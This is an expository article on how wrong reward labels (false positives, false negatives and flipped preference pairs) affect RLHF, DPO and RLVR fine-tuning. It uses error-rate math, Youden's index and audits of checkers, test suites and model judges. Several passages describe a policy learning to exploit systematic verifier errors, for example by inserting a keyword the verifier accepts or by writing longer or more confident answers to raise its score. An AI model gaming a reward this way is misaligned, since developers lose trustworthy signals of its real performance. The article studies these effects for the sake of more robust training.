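# How false-positive and false-negative labels change reward-based fine-tuning of language models

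## Reward-based fine-tuning and the two kinds of labelling error

Reward-based fine-tuning is a stage in the training of large language models in which developers adjust a model according to judgements of its answers. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers to requests. Reward-based fine-tuning needs only a judgement, not an answer to imitate. The judgement is usually a binary choice about which of two answers is better or whether a single answer is correct. People, computer programs and other language models supply these judgements.

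Some of the judgements are wrong, either accepting a bad answer (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). A test suite with a missing case passes a faulty program, while a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The two errors rarely occur at the same rate, and standard training methods treat every label as correct.

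The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. The verifier is whatever labels an answer correct or wrong. It can be a rule, a test suite, a model or a person.

### Learning from preference pairs

The older training loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes its usual form. People compare two answers that the language model gave to the same input. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly.

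To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the labeller picks each half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all pairs, where a is the answer the label names as preferred, so a wrong label swaps a and b. The loss is small when the reward model scores a well above b and large when it scores b well above a.

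The policy's objective in the second half of the loop has two parts:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually produced by SFT. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from π₀, and the weight β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

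Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

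DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) )

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer a and lowers that of the rejected answer b. The step is largest on pairs where the policy's implicit ranking contradicts the label. DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs and draws no new answers.

### Learning from answers scored 0 or 1

Developers can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems automatically. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. One attraction of RLVR is that it seems to remove the errors of a learned reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in their data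 had an unambiguous programmatic check, so they did not need to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Many developers train on both preferences and verifiable rewards. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so the same model can be trained on wrong preference labels during DPO and wrong success judgements during RLVR.

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes as follows. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the original experiments. The verifier scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how far its reward r stands above or below the group:

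A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally, it changes the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

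*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, because their rewards have a small standard deviation. If only one of eight answers passes, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each passing answer when four pass. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so these advantages become 0.875 and 0.5. It also removes a division by answer length that had favoured long wrong answers.

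*DeepSeekMath* kept a KL penalty in the loss, with β = 0.04. The Dr. GRPO paper sets β to zero on the grounds that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate as the policy drifts from its starting point. This is true if the rule makes no errors, but a rule that errs on certain kinds of answer can become less accurate as the policy changes.

### Error rates, Youden's index and precision

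Any binary verifier can do four things. The table gives the probability of each, for a given true state of the answer.

| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 1 − ρ− (true positive) | ρ− (false negative) |
| Answer is wrong | ρ+ (false positive) | 1 − ρ+ (true negative) |

The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Each rate has its own denominator, so each row adds up to 1. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, defines the false-positive rate as accepted wrong answers "divided by truly incorrect completions" and the false-negative rate as rejected correct answers divided by correct completions.

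A single number combines the two rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, take it from the statistician W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950:

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Youden's index J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its labels carry no information, and below 0 it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In training, J is the gap in expected reward between a correct and a wrong answer, because correct answers pass with probability 1 − ρ− and wrong ones with probability ρ+. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the average reward is ρ+ + J·p. (Rad and colleagues use p for the probability of a wrong answer.) The constant ρ+ is the same for every answer, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean.

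Very different verifiers can have the same value of J. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one has J = 0.8, and so does one that rejects 20% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one.

Preference labels need only one error rate, because a labeller who picks the wrong answer of a pair creates a false positive and a false negative at once. This rate is the flip rate ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that ε is below one half, and 1 − 2ε plays the role of J. Flips add to the ordinary uncertainty in the Bradley-Terry model. If a careful labeller would prefer one answer 88% of the time, a flip rate of 10% lowers the observed share to about 80%.

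Error rates are easy to confuse with precision, the share of accepted answers that really are correct. Take a hard question on which the policy is right 5% of the time, and a verifier with both error rates at 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or 32%, are correct, although the verifier judges 90% of all answers rightly. In general

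precision = p(1 − ρ−) / (p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+)

and so it depends on the policy as well as the verifier. With the same verifier and a question that the policy gets right half the time, precision is 90%. Low precision does not by itself turn learning round, since each correct answer in the example is still nine times as likely to earn a reward as each wrong one. It does mean that on hard questions most of the answers that GRPO reinforces are wrong, and these are the questions to which the division by the standard deviation gives extra weight.

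### Random and systematic errors

The two rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, so ρ+ and ρ− stay constant however the policy changes. The standard example is reversing each label with a probability of one in ten. An error is systematic if it depends on another property of the question or the answer. Their experiments include a verifier that rejects correct answers containing a certain formatting mark, and another that accepts any answer containing a particular keyword.

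When a verifier's errors are systematic, its error rates depend on the policy as well as the verifier. For example, a verifier might be perfect except that it accepts every answer containing one particular word. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the word, ρ+ is 0.01, and the verifier would look excellent in an audit. If training later makes the word appear in 60% of wrong answers, ρ+ rises to 0.60, although the verifier has not changed. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

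Some models of noise lie between these cases. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) lets ρ+ and ρ− vary between questions but holds them fixed across all answers to the same question. The policy then has no wording or format to exploit, but it gets a much weaker signal from some questions than from others.

### From noisy classification to noisy rewards

The random model predates language models. Angluin and Laird (1988) illustrated it in *Learning From Noisy Examples* with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers. The official searches each traveller and records the result, but sometimes misses hidden goods or blames an innocent traveller for goods that someone else hid in the luggage. In the model, a reliable process draws examples from a fixed distribution, and a separate process reverses each label independently with probability η. This probability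 must be below one half, because at η = ½ the labels contain no information.

Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can still succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with η + d(1 − 2η). At η = 0.4, a rule that errs on 10% of travellers disagrees with 42% of the labels, compared with 40% for the true rule. This gap of 2 percentage points is a fifth of what it would be without labelling errors, so the learner needs many more examples to detect it.

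In this model both kinds of error have the same rate. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gave each class its own rate, requiring only that the two add up to less than 1, which is the condition J > 0. The paper's ρ₊₁ is the rate at which positive examples receive negative labels, so it corresponds to ρ− here. Unequal rates, unlike equal ones, move a classifier's decision threshold. A classifier trained on clean labels accepts an answer when the chance of its being correct exceeds ½. Trained on noisy labels, the ideal classifier accepts when that chance exceeds (½ − ρ+) / J. With ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0 the threshold falls to 17%, so the classifier becomes too lenient, like the labeller. Natarajan and colleagues also constructed a loss that cancels the noise on average, which later work adapted to preference pairs.

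In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) applied the two-rate model to reinforcement learning. They arranged the error probabilities in a "confusion matrix" of true against observed rewards. For binary rewards, its determinant is J, and their e₊ is again the false-negative rate. For a version of Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, their upper bound on the number of samples needed with corrected rewards grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples the bound. They also warned that errors may accumulate and amplify one another over time in reinforcement learning.

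The warning points to the main difference from classification, which is that the learner in RLVR affects which examples it sees. Angluin and Laird's model keeps the distribution of examples fixed whatever the learner does, and Natarajan and colleagues assume the same. In RLVR, the policy writes the answers that the verifier labels, and each update changes which answers it will write next. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

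This feedback can help. If errors are random and J is positive, correct answers become more likely on average, so p rises and precision rises with it. In the example above, precision rises from 32% to 90% as the policy goes from 5% to 50% correct, even though the verifier is unchanged. With a systematic false positive, the feedback can instead make the labels worse. In one of the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, and its false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1 by about the fiftieth training step.

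The same dependence can make a wrong label harmless, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out for errors in the answer key. Suppose the key has 42 where the right answer is 41. If the policy never produces 42, every answer to that question scores 0 and GRPO learns nothing from it. If the policy sometimes produces 42, those answers are rewarded and become more frequent. The answers the policy can produce change during training, so whether an error does active damage can change too.

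DPO is closer to ordinary classification, since its pairs stay fixed throughout training. RLHF with a reward model also starts with classification on a fixed set of pairs, where the flipped labels may well be random. But the finished reward model is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, so its mistakes depend on what the answer contains. Random labelling errors can therefore become systematic errors by the time the policy trains against the reward model.

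## How often reward labels are wrong, and in which direction

To measure ρ+ and ρ−, researchers need a sample of answers and a second judgement of each one that they trust more than the verifier's. This judgement may come from a person, a stronger model or a longer test suite, all of which also make errors. Instead of ρ+ and ρ−, many audits report either precision or the share of rejected answers that were correct, and both figures depend on how often the policy was right.

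### Rules that compare answers with a key

Most verifiers for mathematics extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key by fixed rules. They rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on questions from four mathematical training sets. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and GPT-4o decided whether each one matched the key. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's decisions and nearly always agreed with them. (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93.)

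Averaged over the four sets, the checker from the Verl training library rejected 14% of correct answers, the Qwen checker 8% and the Hugging Face checker 7%. The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two parse mathematical notation. Rule-based checkers can still fail to recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. On Skywork-OR1, a harder set, the rates were 22%, 14% and 12%, in the same order. On general-science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they were 65%, 42% and 53%.

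Huang and colleagues report precision, which was 98% or higher throughout, rather than the false-positive rate ρ+. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 98.8%, which implies a ρ+ of about 1% if half the answers were correct and about 4% if four fifths were.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They kept the 226,000 answers that were in the expected format but failed Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker. Two language models marked these again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. If nearly all of the million or so answers were in the right format, about 774,000 passed, and ρ−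 was roughly 10%.

The false-negative rate was higher on the 5,000 questions with low pass rates that Xu, Li and colleagues chose for training. About 20% of all sampled answers to these questions were false negatives, so ρ− must have been at least 20%. Choosing questions with low pass rates selects hard ones, but also ones whose correct answers the checker can't recognise. The most common causes of false negatives were words in the answer or the answer key, then formatting, then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

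A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the key. The auditor wrote these answers to test the checkers, so the figures do not measure how often a policy would write such answers. The audit also found a rare false positive from a rule-based checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or larger.

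All these measurements assume the answer key is correct, so they miss the errors that a wrong key causes. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, have errors, and 62% of a sample of questions that ask for a database query had annotation errors.

### Test suites and other partial checks

Test suites err in the other direction, accepting programs whose bugs no test reaches. If the tests are correct, the false-negative rate ρ− is zero. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs with language models and by mutating existing inputs. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per problem the score allowed. The drop measures how much the original tests inflated the scores, not the false-positive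 rate ρ+.

MBPP's original tests, about three for each short Python task, accepted 15.3% of the base model's programs that EvalPlus's roughly 105 extra tests per task rejected. But the extra tests are sometimes wrong too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests during training but failed the extra ones, and confirmed bugs in only 47.6% of them. The rest included artefacts of the test suites. The confirmed share was 45% and 63% in two other model families. If about half of the base model's apparent false positives are real, ρ+ on MBPP is nearer 8% than 15%.

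Competitive-programming sites publish a few example tests and keep the rest hidden, which allows a similar comparison. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared public tests with full ground truth on programs by two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The public tests accepted between 9% and 18% of wrong programs across three benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, this rate, ρ+, was 8.7% on CodeContests and 12.1% on TACO, but 21% of the accepted programs were wrong on CodeContests and 65% on TACO. The second gap is much larger because a smaller share of the model's attempts were correct on TACO. By the precision formula, these numbers imply that it solved about 25% of its CodeContests attempts and 6% of its TACO attempts.

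Programs that check a few necessary conditions accept far more wrong answers. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same study used a program that checks whether an answer has the right format and obeys basic constraints. The program accepted 65% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 44% of Qwen3-8B's.

Tests written by language models are an exception to the lenient pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to close loopholes in existing suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. A suite with such a test rejects correct programs, possibly all of them. The audit also searched for wrong patches that the existing tests would accept, and found them for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. This figure is the share of tasks where a deliberate search succeeded, so ρ+ for an ordinary policy's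 patches could be much lower.

Labels from formal proof checkers can also be wrong, even though a computer verifies every step. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report 4,833 findings from an audit of five benchmarks in the proof language Lean. Some statements were trivially true, so empty proofs earn a reward, and others were impossible to prove.

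### Model judges and reward models

Language models that judge answers are often more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, according to figures Gupta and Joshi take from Cai and colleagues. A rule-based checker in the same comparison had rates of 0% and 10.4%. Judges that score answers against a rubric show a similar pattern. When compared with a panel of stronger models, a weak judge produced 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science rubrics.

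An extreme case comes from Xu, He and colleagues, who asked each model to look for errors in its own answers to olympiad problems. When Qwen3-4B reported an error, the answer was wrong 96% of the time, but it found only 12.5% of its wrong answers, so ρ+ was 87.5%. Their figures imply that it accepted about 94% of its answers and that ρ− was only about 0.5%, which gives a J of 0.12.

Judging an answer is easier when the model is given the answer key. Huang and colleagues tested general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers this way, on the Skywork-OR1 answers. It rejected 4% of correct answers, a third of the Hugging Face checker's rate, and 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. An untrained reasoning model of the same size rejected 28% of correct answers, partly because it overthought simple cases.

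Developers must choose a threshold to turn a reward model's score into a binary label. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, ρ+, and raises the false-negative rate, ρ−. El Mansouri and colleagues measured both rates for three public reward models, and found that the false-negative rate was higher for two of them and the false-positive rate was higher for the third. On grade-school mathematics problems, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, while Llama3.1-8B-ORM accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. On programming problems, RM-Mistral-7B accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of correct ones.

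The mathematics sample had 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, enough to keep sampling error to a few percentage points. The larger doubt is that the researchers made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions and, for code, by inserting bugs. A policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these errors, so the values of ρ+ may not hold in training.

### Human preference labels

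Preference pairs usually have no answer key, so studies report how often two people choose the same answer. The InstructGPT paper reports 73% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group. If every pair had one right choice and each labeller independently missed it with probability ε, two labellers would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². An agreement rate of 73% would then mean that each labeller chose wrongly about 16% of the time.

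However, the same rate can arise without any errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two answers differ in score by 1.6, two careful labellers each pick the better one 84% of the time, and they also agree with each other on 73% of such pairs. Some disagreement reflects taste, as when one person wants a short answer and another wants detail. In that case, training on the majority view discards a real preference rather than correcting a mistake.

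Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both trust a confident tone and choose the same false answer. An agreement rate therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the flip rate ε. Measuring ε requires pairs for which the better answer is known independently.

Human labels of correctness can be checked against the facts, and some are wrong. PRM800K is a large set of human judgements on individual steps in mathematical solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong.

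### Why one measurement is not enough

A verifier's error rates can vary widely across questions and policies. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning and to judge the answers without an answer key. They ranked the questions by how often the models solved them.

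Question difficulty mainly affected false negatives. GPT-4o rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of questions and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Judges tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are grading, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. On hard questions, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the false negatives.

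The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected false positives. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its ρ+ rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so harder questions alone do not explain the difference. Weak models contradict themselves or slip in arithmetic, while strong models make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier catches, so it was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's answers.

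The puzzle results of Xu, He and colleagues fit this pattern. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, did worse on ZebraLogic, and the constraint checks caught more of its errors. With rule-based checkers, false negatives also vary with the strength of the model. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

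Using a more capable judge does not always reduce label errors. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which equals (1 + J) / 2. On hard mathematics it levelled off at about 0.65 however capable the judge was, so J stayed near 0.3. On hard questions of ordinary-language reasoning it fell below 0.5, so J was negative. This can happen on a multiple-choice question with three options if the judge always settles on a wrong one. The judge then rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. If the policy picks the two wrong options equally often, the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, so ρ− = 1, ρ+ = 0.5 and J = −0.5.

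The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors on the same questions. But policies have improved too, and even judges that were reasoning models detected fewer errors in answers from stronger writers. An audit of an early policy's answers can therefore overstate J for later in training, even before the policy learns to exploit any particular judge error. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

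The table lists the rates from which we can calculate or at least bound J. An asterisk marks values derived from other published figures. For the Hugging Face checker, the derivation assumes that half the answers were correct. For the human labellers, it assumes that all disagreement was independent random error.

| Labeller | Answers judged | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face checker | Skywork-OR1 mathematics | 1%* | 12% | 0.87* | Huang and colleagues |
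| Hugging Face checker | General science | 1%* | 53% | 0.46* | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Original MBPP tests | Base model's programs | 8%* to 15.3% | Not measured | At most 0.92* | Gupta and Joshi; Zhang |
| Public tests | CodeContests, Qwen3-4B | 8.7% | 0% | 0.91 | Xu, He and colleagues |
| Public tests | TACO, Qwen3-8B | 17.5% | 0% | 0.83 | Xu, He and colleagues |
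| Constraint checks | ZebraLogic, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 0% | 0.35 | Xu, He and colleagues |
| Model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Qwen3-4B judging itself | Olympiad problems | 87.5% | 0.5%* | 0.12* | Xu, He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a key | Mathematics, Qwen3-32B | 83% | Not stated for this pair | At most 0.17 | Zhou and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Altered mathematics solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
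| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Altered mathematics solutions | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Altered programs | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Human labellers | Preference pairs | 16%* | 16%* | 0.67* | InstructGPT paper |

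## What flipped preference pairs do to reward models and DPO

A flipped label trains a reward model, or a language model tuned with DPO, to score the worse answer of a pair above the better one. If the flips are random and affect fewer than half of the labels, the better answer still tends to score higher, but by less than it should. If the flips depend on the content of the answers, the worse answer can score higher.

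### Random flips compress the learned differences

Take two answers a and b to the same prompt, and let Δ = r(x, a) − r(x, b) be the true difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful labeller prefers a with probability σ(Δ). Now reverse each label with probability ε. The data will name a if the labeller chose a and no flip occurred, or if the labeller chose b and a flip did occur. The probability q that the data name a is therefore

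q = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

A reward model learns its own difference d and predicts a with probability σ(d). Its average loss on this pair is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d). The slope of that loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, which gives

d = log(q / (1 − q)) = log( ((1 − ε)e^Δ + ε) / (εe^Δ + 1 − ε) )

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation in reverse, from the noisy difference to the clean one. They show that it also holds for DPO, where d is the difference between the two implicit rewards β log(π / π₀).

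As long as ε is below one half, d has the same sign as Δ and grows with it, so the better answer keeps the higher score. But d is closer to zero than Δ. It is about (1 − 2ε)Δ for small differences, and it cannot exceed log((1 − ε) / ε), however large Δ is.

| Flip rate ε | Learned d when Δ = 1 | Learned d when Δ = 3 | Learned d when Δ = 5 | Upper limit of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
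| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The limit exists because the loss has the largest gradient on labels to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose every careful labeller would choose a, and one label in ten is wrong. At d = 2.20, the model gives a a 90% chance. Each correct label then pushes d up with a gradient of size 0.1, and each wrong label pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.9. There are nine correct labels for every wrong one, so the gradients cancel and d stops growing, whereas it would keep growing if no labels were flipped.

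This derivation treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives every answer a single score, so the differences between scores have to add up. Random flips compress the differences so that they no longer do, and this alone can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose the true scores are 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for M and 0 for C, the flip rate is ε = 0.1, and labellers compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C. The model learns that A is 2.14 above C, B is 1.42 above M, and M is 1.42 above C. This puts B 2.83 above C, and therefore above A. Such a reversal cannot happen if labellers compare every pair equally often, because a better answer then still wins more of its comparisons.

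### The effect on the policy

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀ · exp(r / β), so the true reward moves the log-odds of a against b by Δ / β from their starting value, while the compressed reward moves them by only d / β. A clean reward would produce the same smaller movement if the KL weight were β · Δ / d. At a flip rate of 10%, this equivalent weight is 1.25β for nearly equal answers, 1.29β for a true difference of 1 and 1.64β for a difference of 3. Flips therefore act like a heavier KL penalty that grows with the true difference, so no single reduction of β undoes them exactly.

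The effect of this compression depends on β. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their true reward difference is 3. At β = 1, the best policy chooses the better answer 95% of the time with clean labels and 86% of the time with 10% of labels flipped. At β = 0.1, even a true difference of 1 makes it choose the better answer more than 99.9% of the time with either set of labels. The experiments below that used β = 0.1 or less still found losses, so compression is unlikely to be the main cause there.

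Flipped labels also increase the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. Without flips, the expected share of labels favoring the better answer exceeds one half by σ(Δ) − ½. A flip rate of ε multiplies that margin by 1 − 2ε. Detecting a margin k times smaller takes about k² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a corrected version of DPO grows as 1 / (1 − 2ε), which implies the same increase in data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives guarantees for a family of uncorrected methods that includes DPO, and the amount of data they require also rises steeply when the flip rate is high or the data are poorly separated.

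### When the two kinds of error have different rates

A flipped label is a false positive and a false negative at once, so the two errors can have different rates only if each pair is read in a fixed direction, for example as the claim "the first answer is better". The false-positive rate ρ+ is then the probability that the labeller chooses the first answer when the second is better, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that the labeller chooses the second when the first is better. A labeller who tends to choose the first answer has a high ρ+ and a low ρ−.

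Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that such unequal rates are equivalent to a single flip rate if the scorer is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two answers only changes the sign of its output. Reward models and DPO meet this condition automatically, because they subtract one answer's score from the other's. A judge model that reads both answers together may not. If f is the share of pairs in which the first answer is better, the equivalent rate is

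ε = f · ρ− + (1 − f) · ρ+

The proof is to swap the two answers in a random half of the pairs and reverse their labels. This changes the sign of both the label and the score difference, so the loss on every pair stays the same. After the swap, the first answer is better in exactly half of the pairs, and errors of both kinds are spread evenly over the two positions. For example, if a labeller fails to choose the better answer 5% of the time when it is first and 25% of the time when it is second, and f is one half, the equivalent flip rate is 15%.

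The theorem also assumes that each rate is below one half and depends only on which answer is truly better. It further requires an answer's position to be unrelated to its content, because the proof uses average rates, which otherwise would not describe each individual pair. Nishimori and colleagues motivate unequal rates with a labeller who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, but this example does not meet that further condition.

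Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first, with ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0. It is then labelled better with probability 0.4 + 0.6σ(Δ), which is above one half whenever careful labellers would choose it more than 17% of the time. A classifier trained on labels with these error rates has the same lowered threshold. If each model's answer is better half the time, the average flip rate is only 20%, yet the reward model ranks many worse answers above better ones. Showing the answers in random order removes the effect of a habit of choosing the first one, but not the effect of a preference for one model's style.

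### Flips that follow content

A small bias toward longer answers can change which answer a reward model ranks higher. Suppose a labeller judges carefully 80% of the time and otherwise picks the longer answer. If careful labellers would choose the shorter answer half the time, 10% of the labels are wrong. Let Δ be the true reward of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one. The labeller prefers the longer answer with probability 0.2 + 0.8σ(Δ). When the two answers are equally good, that probability is 60%, and the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 higher. The longer answer keeps the higher score unless its true reward is lower by more than 0.51. If the 10% of wrong labels were random instead, the reward model would still give the better answer in each pair the higher score.

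The same calculation applies to a confident tone or any other feature that careless labellers favour. A policy trained against such a reward model can raise its score by writing longer or more confident answers.

Content can also affect the flip rate without favouring either answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed flip rate is unrealistic because long or complicated answers are harder to judge. Its method lets the rate vary from pair to pair with the answers' length, their perplexity (how improbable the language model finds the text) and the difference in their rewards. These features enter symmetrically for the two answers, so the flip rate changes how strongly the pair's reward difference is compressed, but the sign is wrong only if that rate exceeds one half. By contrast, even a small bias towards one side reverses the sign for pairs whose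 rewards are close enough.

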